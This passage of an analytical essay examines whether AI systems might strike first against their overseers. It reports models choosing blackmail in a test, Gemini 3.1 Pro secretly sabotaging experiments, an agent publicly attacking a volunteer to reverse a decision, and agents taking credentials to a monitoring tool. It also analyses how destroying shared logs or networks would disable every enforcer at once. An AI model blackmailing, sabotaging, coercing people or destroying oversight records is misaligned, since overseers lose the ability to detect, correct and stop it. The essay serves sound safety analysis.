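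*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers relied on impressive anecdotes, and one later found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting a chimpanzee to make the expected signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask AI researchers to use proper controls and to avoid describing models as if they had human motives. Anthropic did include a control without any threat, so the threat clearly affected the models' behavior, but this doesn't establish that the models feared replacement in any broader sense.

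Training has since changed the results considerably. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has chosen blackmail in the test, according to an Anthropic summary quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not prepared models to act as agents. The earlier models seem to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction.

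A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 partly on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training could suppress the tested behavior without improving behavior elsewhere. Training models to explain why some actions are better than others improved behavior more widely and used much less data.

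Newer models still sometimes act against the people supervising them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which researchers were about to run an experiment that the model had objected to on another model's behalf. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and ten other models never did, although most of those ten sometimes interfered openly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often mentioned that it might be in a test, so these rates don't predict how often models would sabotage work in practice.

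Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent was trying to get him to reverse the decision, and nobody had threatened to shut it down.

These experiments don't closely resemble a first strike on overseers, because the danger to the models was immediate and they acted against individuals without trying to disable an institution. Anthropic notes that a model might also act against people who pose a more distant threat, but did not test this. Dark-forest reasoning depends on attacks against distant threats, so the experiments are better evidence that fear of overseers could be a motive than that a model would strike preventively.

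### One failure that disables every enforcer

A developer, a court, a government and a group of onlookers may all depend on the same set of logs, so their responses to an attack could fail together. Suppose the logs survive 60% of attacks, and each enforcer acts 80% of the time when it has them and never without them. Each enforcer then responds to 48% of attacks. If their failures were independent, at least one of the four would respond 93% of the time. Because they share the logs, at least one responds just under 60% of the time, and adding more enforcers can't raise that above 60%.

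The 2026 investigations by METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on OpenAI's records, and a court or regulator would have needed many of the same ones. If the agents that obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool had destroyed those records, they could have weakened both the company's response and every outside investigation.

Hugging Face's evidence was valuable because it came from a second company, so an attacker would have had to damage both companies' records to prevent the match.

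These limits can also fail together when they depend on the same network. A developer may send shutdown commands over the network its staff use to discuss the alarm, and third parties may learn of the attack through the cloud company that hosts the victim's systems. If an attack disables that network, enforcers may know who is responsible but be unable to stop the system unless someone can cut the power to its data center by hand.

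Enforcers may also rely on the same AI models. Hugging Face lost time in July when the first models it tried refused to help. The US order that disabled two Anthropic models would also have cut off any investigator using them. A government that shuts down a dangerous model could therefore slow the investigation of that model's attack.

Independent copies of logs, held by organizations with different software and networks, would make such failures less likely. They would also give attackers more places to steal sensitive data. A developer could limit that risk by giving outsiders only cryptographic fingerprints of its logs, which would reveal later tampering. But destroyed logs can't be recovered from fingerprints, so someone still has to keep a full copy elsewhere.

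### Are first strikes out of fear rare?

The history of wars between states gives reason to doubt that fear alone produces attacks. According to the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) counted only three pre-emptive wars in about a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Rival states feared each other in many other crises, but neither side struck first to forestall an attack.

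Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* uses bargaining theory to explain why pre-emptive wars are rare. They occur only when the advantage of striking first outweighs the losses from war. If war would destroy 20% of what the sides are fighting over, striking first must raise each side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, some division of the stakes would still leave both sides better off than attacking.

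This explanation may not carry over to AI systems, because an attack on a computer network can do much less collateral damage than a war. If fighting destroys only 2% of the resources, a first-strike advantage of just over one percentage point is enough to rule out a bargain. Enforcers can partly make up for the lower damage by punishing attackers. If each attacker also expects to lose 10% of the resources through punishment, the advantage needed to rule out a bargain rises to about 11 points.

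Reiter's count also covers only pre-emptive wars, in which a state attacks because it believes an enemy is about to attack. In a preventive war, a state attacks to stop a danger that may appear later. Dark-forest reasoning supports both, but its argument about sudden growth is an argument for preventive war, and Goldstein cites historians who regard shifts in power as a major cause of war. The rarity of pre-emptive war is therefore weak evidence about how an AI system would act if it expected a rival to overtake it.

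However, *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) found that preventive attacks generally fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Similarly, if an AI system destroyed a rival's running copies, the rival's developer might rebuild it from backups. A system that understood this would use a lower value of s and have less reason to strike.

Even a low rate of first strikes could be dangerous if AI systems encounter one another far more often than states do. If one tense encounter in 1,000 led to a strike, 10,000 such encounters would produce about ten strikes.
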